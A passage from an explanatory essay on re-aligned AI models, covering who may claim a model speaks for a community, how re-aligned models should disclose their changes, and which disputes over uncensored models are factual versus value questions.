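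How much authority a group needs depends first on what it claims its model represents. A nonprofit doesn't need anyone's permission to release a model reflecting "our view of animal welfare." But calling it "a Buddhist model" makes a claim about other people, and Buddhists can fairly ask whom the group consulted and which school the model follows. Some communities have an institution that can speak for them. The Catholic Church, for example, can state its official teaching, though many Catholics disagree with parts of it. No institution has similar authority over "Western values," the label Nous chose for Arete.

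Whether people can avoid the model also matters. Someone who dislikes Arete can use something else, but a pupil can't easily refuse the model their school has chosen. A school or benefits office should therefore be able to show that someone accountable approved the model's values, and it should give people a way to challenge the model's answers.

A group that claims to represent a community can test the claim by asking a random sample of the community's members to compare the model's answers with alternatives, without telling them which answers are the model's. The group should report how much the members disagreed as well as the average result. Zhang and colleagues' findings suggest that members will often disagree widely.

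### Whether a re-aligned model should disclose its changes

A person who asks for advice has good reason to know whether someone has deliberately changed how the model weighs their interests. The daughter in the driving example might accept advice from a model that counts strangers as much as her family, but she may read that advice differently if she knows how the model weighs them. Developers also need this information. With better records, Nous could have learned before running its own tests that it should not use Nemotron as a teacher model.

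A model can be wrong even about who built it. Olmo 3, for example, named OpenAI as its maker after training on GPT-4o's answers. The group therefore has to publish the information separately rather than rely on people asking the model, and hosts should display it beside the model. For other developers, it should include the exact starting model, the principles, the training data or a detailed description of it, and test results from before and after, including side effects. For users, one plain sentence may be enough, such as "We trained this assistant to give other people's safety the same weight as your family's."

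Disclosure has limits. A dishonest group can leave things out, and anyone who copies the model can delete the notice. A label such as "neutral" or "Western" can mislead people more than no label, since readers will interpret it differently. But these are reasons to describe the changes specifically, and an honest group that already has its principles and test results can publish them with little extra work.

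### Disputes of fact and disputes of value

People on different sides of these arguments often disagree about what would happen, as well as about what matters. Research could settle some of the disagreements about what would happen.

| Question of fact | Evidence that could change minds | Question of value that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Do models without safeguards cause more serious harm? | Investigations of real incidents that establish whether the person could have done the same with a search engine or an unmodified model | How much risk to others may an owner impose? |
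| Can developers' safeguards survive retraining? | Independent tests after fine-tunes of increasing size | Which subjects may a developer put off limits? |
| Can a prompt replace re-alignment? | The same principles given to one model in a prompt and to another through training, with tests on long tasks and against users who argue back | Should the business or the person typing have the final say? |
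| Does public input change how a model behaves? | Blind ratings by a new sample of the same public, including people unfamiliar with AI | When may a majority set values for a minority? |

Even very good evidence on the first question would not fully resolve the disagreement between Hartford and his critics. If researchers showed that models without safeguards led to a few extra deaths a year, both sides could accept the figure and still disagree about whether it justifies limiting what everyone else may run on their own computers.
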